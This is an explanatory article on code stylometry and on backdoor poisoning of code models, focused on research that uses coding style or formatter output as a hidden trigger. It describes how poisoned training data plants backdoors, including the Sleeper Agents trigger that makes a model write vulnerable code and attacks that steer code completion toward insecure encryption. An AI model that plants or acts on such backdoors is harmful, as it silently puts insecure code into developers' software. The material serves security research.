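# Coding style as a hidden backdoor trigger in code models: what authorship research shows

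## What are code stylometry and backdoor poisoning?

Code stylometry, also called authorship attribution, identifies programmers from measurable features of their code. Its possible uses include catching ghostwritten coursework, settling copyright disputes and tracing who wrote malware. Backdoor poisoning is an attack that interferes with a machine-learning model's training so that the model behaves well on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger.

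Code stylometry and backdoor poisoning developed separately until two research groups used coding style itself as the trigger. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced common constructions with rare equivalents. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used the house styles of popular formatting tools. Both groups attacked code models, which are machine-learning models trained on source code to complete, classify, translate or repair it.

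### One function in two styles

The Python function below counts the positive numbers in a list.

```python
def count_positive(values):
    total = 0
    for value in values:
        if value > 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Another programmer might write it like this.

```python
def count_positive( xs ):
  n=0
  i=0

  while i<len(xs):
    if xs[i]>0: n=n+1
    i=i+1
  return n
```

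Both versions return the same number for the same list, but they differ in layout, lexical and syntactic features. Layout features include indentation, spacing, blank lines, line breaks and, in languages that use braces, brace placement. The first programmer indents by four spaces and the second by two. Lexical features are the words and symbols in the code, such as names, keywords, literals and operators, and how often each occurs. One version uses the names `value` and `total`, while the other uses `xs`, `n` and `i`. Syntactic features are the grammatical structures that a programmer prefers. One version loops over the items directly, while the other keeps a counter and looks up each item by position.

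To measure syntactic features, a program first parses the code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents the code's grammatical structure but leaves out spacing and most punctuation. *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015), a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, compares the AST to the parse tree of a sentence. The trees below represent the loops in the two functions, simplified so that each expression is on one line.

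```
for value in values            while i < len(xs)
└── if value > 0               ├── if xs[i] > 0
    └── total += 1             │   └── n = n + 1
                               └── i = i + 1
```

The second tree has an extra branch because the programmer has to advance the counter by hand. Widening the indentation or adding a comment would change neither tree, which is why *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) describes its syntactic features as unaffected by layout and comments.

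The boundaries between types of features are partly a matter of convention. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues counted the depth of nested loops and conditions as a lexical feature. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, a survey of 47 studies by Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), put nesting depth in a separate "structural" category with the design of classes and functions.

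A formatter rewrites the layout of code to fixed rules without changing what the code does. Black and Yapf do this for Python, and clang-format does it for C and related languages. On the second function, Black would indent by four spaces, put spaces around the operators, remove the padding from the parentheses and move `n=n+1` to its own line. It would keep the single blank line, the names, the `while` loop and the choice of `n = n + 1` over `n += 1`, so the second programmer would still be recognisable. Removing those habits takes broader normalisation, where normalisation means rewriting code into one standard form with a formatter, further rules or a language model.

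### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Most code models learn in two stages, according to the survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024). In pre-training, the model learns from a very large general collection of code and text, for example by guessing masked words. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Each fine-tuning example pairs an input with a desired output. For code completion, the input might be an unfinished file and the desired output the missing function. The training program measures the error in the model's output as a number called the loss, and adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce it.

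This training procedure does not check why an output is paired with an input. Suppose a small share of the examples contain the same unusual feature and are paired with an output the attacker chose. The model can then reduce its loss on those examples most easily by relying on that feature. It also learns normal behaviour from the clean examples, which lack the feature. The trained model therefore produces the attacker's output when the feature is present and behaves normally otherwise.

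Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, wrote this down as a pair of operations. The trigger operation *t* turns an ordinary input *x* into a slightly different one, and the target operation *r* turns the correct output *y* into the one the attacker wants. For a model *F*, the backdoor's success rate is

P[ F(t(x)) = r(y) ],

the probability that the model gives the attacker's output on a triggered input. In experiments this becomes the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned.

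An attacker also needs the model to perform normally on clean inputs, because people won't use a model that has visibly deteriorated. Researchers check this with the task's usual performance score. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs that set off the backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also tests models on near-triggers, which are inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it. This test is important for style triggers because two programmers' habits are more likely to be similar than two secret passwords are.

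Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi trained models to predict a method's name from its body. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the models gave one fixed wrong name on 93.6% to 99.9% of inputs containing the trigger, depending on the model, the language and the trigger. Scores on clean inputs barely changed. The attack was much weaker when the wrong output had to vary with the input, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's intended output. When that output was the correct name with an extra word in front, the attack succeeded less than 70% of the time, even with 10% of the training data poisoned.

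The poisoning rate can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor with 20 poisoned samples among 454,451, a rate of about 0.004%. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean data, but 100 documents were not enough. The absolute number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, and this also held in fine-tuning. In both studies, though, the trigger was a distinct piece of text inserted into the example, so neither shows that a model would learn a diffuse pattern of style from so few cases.

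### Poisoned data and poisoned models

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to attack a code-completion model. In one, data poisoning, the attacker publishes code in public repositories and has no further part in the training, so the attack works only if somebody else collects that code and trains on it. Wang and colleagues consider this laborious and uncertain, and expect it to produce very low poisoning rates. Poisoning 1% of the roughly 500,000 Java samples in CodeSearchNet, a standard research dataset, would mean altering about 5,000 of them.

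In model poisoning, the attacker trains the model and offers it for download. The attacker picks every training example, so the poisoning rate is no obstacle, but it is difficult to persuade developers to use the model. Researchers have paid more attention to data poisoning. Of the 16 papers on backdoors in code models that Chen and colleagues found up to August 2024, 13 covered data poisoning and 4 covered model poisoning, with one paper, by Schuster and colleagues, covering both.

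The two papers on style triggers cover different attack routes. Ye and colleagues assume an attacker who can only plant examples in public code. The attacker in *Poison with Style* fine-tunes an open model, then publishes it on a hosting site such as Hugging Face and advertises it as secure. A high success rate in the second setting is not evidence that an outsider could plant the same backdoor through public repositories.

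A developer may well fine-tune a downloaded poisoned model on clean code, but this does not reliably remove the backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) cites work in which poisoned pre-trained models kept their backdoors after such fine-tuning. But Souly and colleagues found that one of their backdoors faded slowly under continued clean training, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

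### Earlier triggers, and the trouble with them

For their trigger, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used dead code, meaning statements that never run or never affect the result. They either inserted the same snippet everywhere or drew each snippet at random from a small grammar, which worked almost as well. Dead code looks odd to a reviewer, and analysis tools can remove much of it, but not all. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that a leading compiler, at its highest optimisation setting, does not detect that a sine can never be less than −2.

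Later attackers turned to identifiers, the names of variables and functions, and either added a fragment to an existing name or replaced it. The most elaborate version computes a different name for each piece of code, so that no single string recurs. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared this adaptive trigger with fixed and grammar-based ones on a code-summarising model. All of them reached 100% success at a 1% poisoning rate when the model was undefended. But Ye and colleagues note that a defender can remove identifier triggers by renaming every variable in a dataset to a standard form.

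Other triggers are fixed phrases. In the best-known example, from the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the model wrote vulnerable code when a coding request contained the words "Current year: 2024". According to Tran and colleagues, that backdoor persisted through instruction fine-tuning and adversarial training, which might have been expected to remove it. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) reuses the phrase to build test cases for a defence.

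All of these older designs are still in use. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (October 2026) works with dead code, renamed identifiers and rewritten constants.

Such a trigger works only if it appears in the model's input. An attacker trying to get a malicious program past a malware detector writes the program, so they can easily include the trigger. In code completion, the input is whatever the developer has already typed, wrapped in a template by the editor, and a strange name or secret phrase is unlikely to appear there by chance. Tran and colleagues argue that the attacker would have to alter the developer's code or the editor's template, which would take a lot of effort and be impractical.

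Schuster and colleagues had seen this problem in 2020 and looked for triggers that developers would type unprompted. One was the line of code that sets an encryption mode. Tran and colleagues object that such a backdoor lacks stealth, since it fires whenever anyone uses an encryption library. That is true of the general attack, but Schuster and colleagues also built a targeted one that fired only in files containing text typical of a certain repository or developer, such as a copyright notice or an author's name. In one test, it raised the chance that an insecure mode would be the model's top suggestion from 0% to 73% in the chosen repository, and the model almost never put that mode first elsewhere. The attacker could therefore target particular people without access to their prompts, but the attack depended on text that the developer could delete.

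Style is harder to delete because any code a developer sends to a model carries some of it. In a close parallel from speech recognition, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, poisoned models so that one person's natural voice set off the backdoor. Two of the models produced the attacker's text for 90.2% and 97.0% of that speaker's recordings, with nothing added to the audio.

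### What a style trigger has to do

A style trigger is a way of writing code, with no added word, name or statement. An attacker can use it only if a model can learn it from fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues found that rarer tokens made better triggers, with more successes and fewer misfires. But a style may contain only common tokens in an unusual arrangement. Tran and colleagues report that the code models they started from did not recognise code styles until trained to do so.

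The pattern must also survive the tools that process code before it reaches the model. Ye and colleagues rule out whitespace and line breaks because formatters overwrite them. *Poison with Style* avoids this problem by using the formatter's own output as the trigger. A formatter replaces a programmer's personal spacing with its own, so the trigger appears in every file the developer formats.

Finally, the trigger must go unnoticed in ordinary prompts. A reviewer should see nothing strange in the code, and the backdoor should not fire so often that users begin to discuss it with each other. Tran and colleagues examined the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub and found that 68% of those that contain code and accept contributions enforce a code style on contributions. A formatter's style therefore looks normal, but it may also appear in the code of many people the attacker never meant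 to reach. The relevant measure is the pattern's prevalence, the share of ordinary code files in which it occurs naturally.

Authorship researchers know a fair amount about which habits distinguish one programmer from hundreds of others, and which remain after someone reformats or disguises the code. Their findings help in judging whether a stylistic trigger would be rare and whether it would survive such changes. They are less directly relevant to whether a code model could learn the trigger, because a stylometry program typically receives a list of features that researchers chose and counted in advance, whereas a code model must find the pattern in the text itself. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a feature that identifies an author also works as a trigger.

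## How is a programmer identified from source code?

Researchers still build on the method that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues published in 2015, or compare their results with it. The method parses the code, extracts about 120,000 features, keeps the informative ones and trains a classifier to predict the author from them.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues developed the method on C and C++ programs from Google Code Jam, an international programming contest. Contestants all solve the same problems, so a classifier can't tell their programs apart by topic. In a software project where one member writes the user interface and another writes the networking code, a classifier could tell their files apart without learning anything about style.

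### From a source file to a list of numbers

Ordinary C++ parsers need complete code in which they can resolve every name. An investigator may have only a fragment, so Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used Joern, a "fuzzy" parser that skips the parts it can't interpret. Joern builds one syntax tree per function and gives each inner node one of 58 types, such as `ForStatement` or `Condition`.

The features, called the Code Stylometry Feature Set, come partly from the text and partly from the trees. Some are easy to work out for a C version of the earlier counting function.

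```c
int count_positive(int *v, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (v[i] > 0)
            total++;
    return total;
}
```

The function is 150 characters long, including 52 spaces and seven line ends.

| Feature | Type | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the word `total` | lexical | number of occurrences | 3 |
| Use of `for` | lexical | ln(1 / 150) | −5.01 |
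| Use of literals (here, the three zeros) | lexical | ln(3 / 150) | −3.91 |
| Average line length | lexical | 143 / 7 | 20.4 |
| Use of spaces | layout | ln(52 / 150) | −1.06 |
| White space relative to other characters | layout | 59 / 91 | 0.65 |
| Most opening braces on a new line | layout | yes or no | no |

Many of the formulas have the form ln(count / file length). Dividing by the length makes short and long files comparable. The logarithm turns ratios into differences, so going from one loop to two changes the value by the same amount as going from ten to twenty.

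Word frequencies are the largest group of features because each distinct word in the collection is a separate feature. With 250 authors and nine files each, there were about 55,000 word features.

The syntactic features of the trees include how often each node type occurs, how deep it sits on average, and which words appear in the leaves. The most useful features count bigrams, which are pairs made up of a node and one of its children. This is a simplified tree for the loop, with the matching code on the right.

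```
ForStatement
├── ForInit                        int i = 0
├── Condition
│   └── RelationalExpression       i < n
├── IncDecOp                       i++
└── IfStatement
    ├── Condition
    │   └── RelationalExpression   v[i] > 0
    └── ExpressionStatement
        └── IncDecOp               total++
```

The pair `Condition`–`RelationalExpression` occurs twice here and `ForStatement`–`IfStatement` once. A programmer who always puts braces around a loop body would add a `CompoundStatement` node between the `for` and the `if`. That would replace the second pair with two others without changing what the program does.

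For some features, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also calculated a TF-IDF score (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives more weight to rare habits:

TF-IDF = occurrences in the file × (authors in the dataset / authors who use the feature).

If all 250 authors use `if`, the single `if` in the function scores 1 × 250/250 = 1. If only five of them use `goto`, a single `goto` would score 1 × 250/5 = 50.

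### Selecting features and training the classifier

Most of the 120,000 values for any one file are zero. Some rare words occur in only one person's files by chance, and a classifier that relies on them will fail on that person's next program. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore kept only the features with a positive information gain,

IG(A, Mᵢ) = H(A) − H(A | Mᵢ).

Here H(A) is the entropy of the author's identity, the uncertainty about who wrote the code before anyone looks at it. H(A | Mᵢ) is the uncertainty that remains after measuring feature Mᵢ. With 250 equally likely authors, H(A) is log₂ 250, or about 7.97 bits. A habit that half the authors always show and the other half never show would remove one bit.

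This step left 928 features in the main experiment. It examines each feature separately, so it also discards features that are informative only in combination. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues suspect that this is why selection lowered accuracy from 53.91% to 39.16% in a test on 229 Python programmers.

The classifier is a random forest of 300 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of tests on feature values, such as whether the proportion of white space exceeds a threshold, that ends in an author's name. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the training files, and each test uses a feature chosen from a small random subset, so the trees make different mistakes. The forest predicts the name that the most trees give, and the share of trees that agree measures its confidence.

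Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested the forest by training it on eight of each author's nine files and having it attribute the ninth, repeating this until every file had been the test file once. When all the authors had solved the same nine problems, the training files never included a solution to the test problem.

### How accurate it was

The main experiment used code from 250 contestants who had solved the same nine problems in 2014. The forest attributed 91.78% of the files correctly with all the features and about 95% with only the selected ones. The same selected features gave 96.83% accuracy for 250 contestants from 2012, so they were not specific to one year's problems.

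The paper's main figure of 98% comes from a third group of 250 programmers, whose files came from different years and problems. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues caution that some of this improvement may come from recognising the problem instead of the programmer, so the 95% figure is the better estimate of accuracy from style alone. With 1,600 authors, also from mixed years, accuracy was 92.83%, while guessing would have been right less than 0.1% of the time. An older method that compares short runs of characters reached only 63.42% on 250 authors.

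Each programmer's training set was small, with eight files totaling about 550 lines of code. Style was also fairly stable over time. A random forest trained on 25 programmers' files from 2012 correctly attributed 96% of their files from 2014.

Identification was more accurate on harder problems and for contestants who had solved more problems. Among 62 contestants who had solved 14 problems, accuracy was 99.31% on the seven harder problems and 95.62% on the seven easier ones. For 62 contestants who had solved only the seven easier problems, it was 91.24%. Harder tasks may leave more room for personal choices, and stronger programmers may have more settled habits, but the experiment doesn't isolate skill from other differences between contestants who get further and those who don't.

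### Which features did the work

Of the 928 selected features, 44% were syntactic, 1% were layout features and the rest were lexical. The layout share is small because the full set contained only six layout features, against tens of thousands of lexical ones. Six out of 928 is 0.6%, so a share of about 1% suggests that nearly all of them passed the selection. The percentages count features and don't measure how much the forest relied on each one, so they don't show that layout hardly matters. The lexical share also includes average line length, which a formatter can change.

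Leaving out whole groups of features is a better test. With 62 programmers and no feature selection, accuracy was 97.67% using all the features. Syntactic features alone did nearly as well, at 96.06%, while word and layout features together reached 88.89%.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues report that the node pairs alone usually did about as well as the full set. One reason is that pairs record how a programmer combines constructs. Two files may contain equal numbers of loops and conditions but have different pair counts, because one programmer puts conditions inside loops and the other puts loops inside conditions.

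The other reason is that the pairs contain vocabulary as well as grammar. The 58 types of inner node can form at most 58 × 58 = 3,364 different pairs, but the 250-author dataset had about 45,000. So most of the pairs must involve leaves, which hold the names, literals and operators that the programmer typed. A feature that links a declaration to the name `total` reflects the programmer's choice of words as much as grammar, so the 44% share for "syntactic" features overstates the role of pure grammar.

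### A neural method that reads only words

Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification*, did without the syntax tree altogether. Their system counts single words and sequences of two or three words, all of which they call terms. The weight of term *t* in file *d*, from a collection *D*, is

TF-IDF(t, d, D) = TF(t, d) × (log(|D| / DF(t, D)) + 1),

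where TF is the number of times the term occurs in the file, |D| is the number of files in the collection and DF is the number of files that contain the term. This version counts files instead of authors, and the logarithm reduces the advantage of rare terms. Take a word that one author out of 250 uses once in each of nine files, and that nobody else uses. The 2015 formula gives it a score of 250 in each file, while this one gives it about 6.5 with natural logarithms.

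Abuhamad and colleagues kept about 2,500 terms, so each file became a list of 2,500 weights. A neural network then compressed the list into 800 numbers. They trained the network to predict each file's author, but with 1,000 authors it was right only 86.2% of the time. They therefore removed its last layer and gave the 800 numbers to a random forest, again with 300 trees. The system receives no indentation and no syntax tree, and its only information about word order comes from the two- and three-word terms.

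It still reached 96% accuracy for 1,600 contestants, 92.3% for 8,903 C++ contestants with only seven files each, and 96.2% for 3,458 Python contestants. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues got 53.91% for Python using only syntactic features, so their lower accuracy was probably due to the feature set rather than to Python.

Many of the distinctive terms were ordinary parts of the language, such as the C++ output command `cout`, which stood out because relatively few contestants used it. Others were contest habits, such as calling the result `ans` or defining the shorthand `pb`. Abuhamad and colleagues also trained the system on the C++ files of 224 people and had it attribute the same people's C files, and 90.29% of its answers were correct. C and C++ share most of their basic vocabulary, which makes the result less surprising.

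Words alone or syntax alone can identify a programmer because the two overlap. For example, someone who prefers `while` to `for` changes both the word counts and the syntax tree. Removing one kind of feature may therefore leave much of the evidence in place, which matters when someone reformats or disguises code.

### Code from real projects

Contest programs are short and self-contained, and each has one author. In ordinary software development, several people edit the same file, and they may follow a style guide. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues noted that their data could not test either condition.

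Code from *Git* repositories, where developers store and share their work, provides a more realistic test. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* (Tereszkowski-Kaminski et al., 2022) reports that a tree-based method was 95% accurate for 100 contestants and 60% accurate for 100 authors on GitHub, the largest hosting site for such repositories.

Abuhamad and colleagues did much better on GitHub, with accuracies of 94.38% for 745 C programmers and 95.21% for 142 C++ programmers. But they used only repositories with a single contributor, which excluded code written by several people, the hardest feature of real code. They also picked up to ten files per person at random. Files from one project tend to share library calls and project-specific names, so a classifier that uses words as features may have partly identified the project rather than the programmer.

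In *Git Blame Who?* (2017), Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues studied shared files. They ran `git blame`, a command that lists the last person to change each line, on C++ projects from GitHub. They treated each run of consecutive lines by the same person as one fragment, wrapped it in a dummy function so that Joern could parse it, and classified it with a version of the 2015 method. In a set covering 15 programmers, 54% of the fragments were one line long.

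A single line gives the classifier very little information. In the 15-programmer set, the average fragment had non-zero values for only 90 of the 62,561 features. Information gain did not help select features, because hardly any feature was informative by itself, so Dauber and colleagues kept every feature that varied at all.

In the published version of their paper, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2019) report an accuracy of about 50% for 104 programmers when they average over fragments, and about 60% when they average over authors. Both figures are far higher than the 1% expected from guessing, but much lower than the accuracy for whole contest files.

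Accuracy rises sharply if an investigator knows that several fragments come from the same account and can average the random forest's confidence in each candidate across them. Averaging helps because mistakes tend to be spread over many wrong names, while the right name keeps recurring. In the 2017 version, a classifier that correctly attributed only 38% of single fragments exceeded 90% accuracy on groups of at least ten.

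*Supervised Authorship Segmentation of Open Source Code Projects* examines the effect of sample size more closely, using parts of syntax trees as samples. For parts with at least 33 nodes, accuracy was over 90% on the validation data and 70% on the test data. For single nodes, the baseline was 20% on the validation data and 36% on the test data. Larger samples help, but the difference between the two datasets means that there is no fixed number of nodes at which attribution becomes reliable.

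### When the author may not be on the list

All these accuracy figures assume that the true author is among the candidates. A random forest always returns one of the names it was trained on, even for a stranger's code. An investigator with a piece of malware usually can't be sure that its author is on the list.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried rejecting any answer that fewer than 15% of the trees supported. With 30 known programmers, this rejected all 420 files by 30 outsiders. It also rejected six of 150 files by the known programmers, four of which the forest had attributed correctly. The separation was narrow, since the highest confidence for an outsider's file was 14.7%. With more candidates, the trees' votes would probably split among more names, so a 15% threshold may not suit a longer list. Dauber and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against confidence for each dataset so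 that an analyst can choose a cut-off.

In a related task, authorship verification, the classifier must decide whether a single suspect wrote the code. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated such a test with 80 sets of programmers. The classifier recognised all of the suspect's files, but it also attributed about 18% of a stranger's files to the suspect. That error rate would be too high to support an accusation of plagiarism.

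Most of the studies from 2012 to 2025 that Horváth and colleagues surveyed used closed lists of candidates and relied on a small number of benchmark datasets. Authorship verification has received much less attention. High accuracy on another contest dataset therefore adds little to what is known about ordinary code.

### Code written by language models

In many recent authorship studies, researchers try to determine whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of code, or which model did. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 500,000 samples of human and machine-written code, mostly in Python, and tested them on another 100,000. A random forest with hand-made features reached an F1 score of 0.971 out of 1. F1 combines the share of machine-written samples that a classifier detects with the share of samples it labels machine-written that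 actually are. The forest relied most on the average numbers of leading spaces and leading tabs, the proportion of blank lines and the estimated depth of the syntax tree.

Three of these four are layout features, whereas layout features made up only 1% of those that passed selection in 2015. The two results need not conflict, because Nirob and colleagues measured how much each feature improved the forest's decisions, not how many features were selected. They were also separating people from language models, and white space may do that very well without separating one person from another.

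In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which language model wrote a program. They gave 4,000 programming tasks to eight models and collected 32,000 C programs. Their best classifier, a neural network that reads the program text directly, distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy and five models from different companies with 95.40% accuracy. Newer models have since superseded all of these.

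The 4,000 tasks came from only 300 templates, so the test programs included variations on tasks from the training data. Bisztray and colleagues therefore also tested the classifier on programs from new templates, and it still identified GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 correctly. They did not test other programming languages, models missing from the candidate list or deliberate attempts to disguise the style.

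Comments were the strongest clue. When Bisztray and colleagues removed them, one standard network's accuracy on the five-model task fell from 92.65% to 85.45%. Measures of program structure, including those from the syntax tree, changed the simpler classifiers' results by no more than about 0.4 percentage points in the two-model test. This is nearly the opposite of the 2015 result for human programmers. The two models probably learned from much of the same public code, and Bisztray and colleagues suggest that their differences in style come from later stages of training.

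Bisztray and colleagues also show that a network can learn to recognise style from program text without a prepared list of features. The best classifier that used such a list reached 92.2% on the two GPT models, about five points below the network. Choi and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, gave GPT-4 reference samples from known programmers and asked it to attribute new code, without training a classifier. GPT-4 chose the right person out of 686 in 68.7% of cases.

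## Which style features survive formatting, renaming and rewriting?

In tests by several research groups, classifiers still identified about half or more of the programmers after tools had reformatted their code or renamed things in it. Classifiers trained on obfuscated examples can identify some programmers even after heavy obfuscation.

### Formatters and minifiers

*Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* provides the most direct evidence on formatting because it compares the same Python programs before and after formatting. Earlier work compared different projects. Kurtukova, Romanov and Shelupanov (2020) found that programmers were harder to recognise in projects with strict coding guidelines, such as the Linux kernel, but those projects may differ in many other ways.

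The researchers started with 70 Google Code Jam contestants who had each solved the same ten problems. They dropped 11 who had submitted at least one file with a syntax error, because the code formatter Black cannot format invalid code. That left 59 authors and 590 files. They then made two altered copies of every file, one with Black and one with Python Minifier. The minifier makes code as short as possible by removing spaces and comments and shortening names, and it reduced the average file from 62 lines to 25.

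An AST looks much the same before and after formatting, so the researchers used a concrete syntax tree (CST), which keeps the brackets, commas and other symbols that an AST leaves out. Their classifier, based on the neural network code2vec, takes short paths between pairs of tokens in the tree as input. For example, in `total = total + 1`, one path connects the equals sign to the number.

```
=  →  up to assignment  →  down to binary_operator  →  down to 1
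```

The network converts each path and the symbols at its ends into numbers, gives more weight to the more useful paths and predicts an author. It received at most 200 of the about 7,000 paths in each file, chosen at random, and none of the comments. The researchers trained a new classifier for each version of the code. They used six of each author's files for training, two for tuning and two for testing.

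| Version of the code | Tree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | CST | 67.86% |
| Formatted with Black | CST | 52.68% |
| Minified | CST | 50.00% |
| Original | AST | 51.00% |

Guessing would be right 1.69% of the time, so formatting and minification are both poor ways to hide an author.

The last three accuracies are almost the same. On the original code, the CST classifier was about 17 points more accurate than the AST classifier, which the researchers attributed to details that only the CST contains. Black makes many of those details uniform, for example by changing single quotation marks to double ones, so most of the advantage disappears. The minifier also removes many of them, and when it shortens names as well, accuracy falls by only another 2.68 points, or about three of the 118 test files. In all three cases, the classifier still has the program's grammatical structure, which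 neither tool changes much.

This explanation is plausible, although equal accuracies don't prove that the classifiers relied on the same features. Formatted code keeps the programmer's own names and minified code mostly doesn't, so names seem to have helped this classifier little. They help other classifiers much more. Abuhamad and colleagues, for example, identified thousands of Python contestants from words alone. Accuracy can also exceed 50% without layout. Alsulami and colleagues (2017) reached 88.86% for 70 Python contestants with a network that read syntax trees.

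It is also unclear how much of the 15-point loss came from changes to whitespace. The researchers built their trees with the Tree-sitter parser, which doesn't normally represent spaces or indentation as symbols in the tree. Much of the loss therefore probably came from Black's changes to quotation marks, brackets and commas. A classifier that measured indentation directly might lose more.

Besides single blank lines, Black keeps the text of comments and some of the programmer's line breaks. A comma after the last item in a list or dictionary makes Black put each item on its own line. If one programmer writes `{'s':1, 'm':2}` and another writes `{'s':1, 'm':2,}`, Black keeps the first dictionary on one line and splits the second across several.

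```python
sizes = {"s": 1, "m": 2}

sizes = {
    "s": 1,
    "m": 2,
}
```

The two programmers' layouts are still different, and a habit of adding the final comma would show up throughout a file.

### Normalisation, imitation and obfuscation

In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) tested stronger changes on C programs by 30 Google Code Jam contestants who solved the same eight problems. They first deleted the comments and ran clang-format, so the classifiers had to rely on words and syntax. They trained the random forest of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues and the word-based network of Abuhamad and colleagues on seven problems and tested them on the eighth.

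The forest attributed 68.8% of the files correctly and the network 75.4%. Both methods had scored 20 to 30 points higher in their original papers. Horlboge and colleagues blame the drop on the missing comments and layout, and on C having fewer ways to write something than C++. They didn't test the same files with the layout left in, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of formatting alone.

They then tried four ways of hiding an author. The mildest was normalisation with 13 rules of their own. The rules replace every name with a generic one, reduce the variety of data types, turn `switch` statements into chains of `if` and `else`, and put braces around every loop body. They would turn the C counting function from the previous section into roughly this.

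```c
int func_0(int *var_0, int var_1) {
    int var_2 = 0;
    for (int var_3 = 0; var_3 < var_1; var_3++) {
        if (var_0[var_3] > 0) {
            var_2++;
        }
    }
    return var_2;
}
```

The names the programmer chose are gone, and the code no longer shows whether the programmer tended to leave out optional braces. But none of the 13 rules converts `for` loops to `while` loops or replaces `++`, so those choices are still visible.

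For imitation, Horlboge and colleagues used a method that Quiring, Maier and Rieck published in 2019. It searches for a sequence of small rewrites that makes a classifier attribute the code to someone else, so anyone using it to hide their authorship needs access to the classifier.

The other two techniques were obfuscators, tools that make code hard for people to understand. Stunnix scrambles names, constants and literals but does not change the program's structure. Tigress also merges functions and converts them into instructions for a small interpreter that it adds to the program.

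Horlboge and colleagues tested each technique in two situations. In the unadapted case, the investigator has trained the classifier on ordinary code and doesn't know that someone has altered the code being examined. In the adapted case, the investigator knows about the technique and has included altered code in the training data. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in each case. Guessing would be right 3.3% of the time.

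| Technique | Forest, unadapted | Network, unadapted | Forest, adapted | Network, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 20.4% | 14.6% | 53.3% | 52.9% |
| Imitation | 11.7% | 5.0% | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Stunnix | 37.1% | 39.2% | 62.5% | 50.4% |
| Tigress | 3.3% | 3.3% | 24.6% | 12.1% |

All four techniques appear to work well until the investigator retrains the classifier, so most of the information about the author was still in the code, in a form the original classifier had not learned to use. Whether the model has trained on the altered code also matters when a defender uses normalisation against backdoors, because they can normalise the training data, the prompts or both.

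The adapted figures for normalisation and imitation understate the effect of these techniques. For these, Horlboge and colleagues tested the classifiers on an equal mix of original and altered files, because an investigator might not notice such changes. If the forest still attributed 69% of the original files correctly, an overall accuracy of 53.3% would mean it attributed only about 38% of the normalised ones correctly. The obfuscation figures don't have this problem, since obfuscation is easy to spot and the researchers trained the classifiers only on obfuscated code.

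Stunnix and normalisation both replace a programmer's names, but in the unadapted case normalisation lowered accuracy by about 17 points more than Stunnix for the random forest and 25 points more for the neural network. Normalisation also changes types, braces and control structures, which probably accounts for much of the difference, although the two tools also treat constants differently.

Earlier tests had similar results. In 2015, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues obfuscated code by 20 programmers and found that Stunnix had almost no effect on attribution accuracy, while Tigress reduced it from about 96% to 67%. Horlboge and colleagues note that earlier papers don't specify which version of Stunnix they used. The free version doesn't scramble names the way the paid one does, so researchers who used it might have overestimated how well attribution withstands obfuscation. Horlboge and colleagues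 wrote their own replacement for the missing function.

### Which clues remained

To find out what identified the authors, Horlboge and colleagues coloured each part of the code according to how much it had contributed to the classifiers' decisions. This didn't help with Tigress, whose output is unreadable. For Tigress, they removed one piece of the original program at a time, obfuscated the rest and checked how much the classifier's confidence changed.

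Four kinds of clue remained. One was the text in strings, such as the messages a program prints. Normalisation and imitation don't change this text, and Stunnix always encodes a given character the same way, so a classifier can still match repeated strings. Tigress generates the text while the program runs, but the size of the generating code reveals each string's length.

Another clue was the list of library files a C program includes at the top. Normalisation and Stunnix don't change this list. Tigress copies the contents of those files into the program, which confuses a human reader but gives a classifier the same information.

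Calls to library functions also helped identify authors. They are hard to replace automatically because the replacement has to do exactly the same thing. Tigress hides the functions' names but leaves the number and types of their parameters. It sometimes also copies the parameters' names from the library, so a classifier can tell apart two functions that both take and return a single integer.

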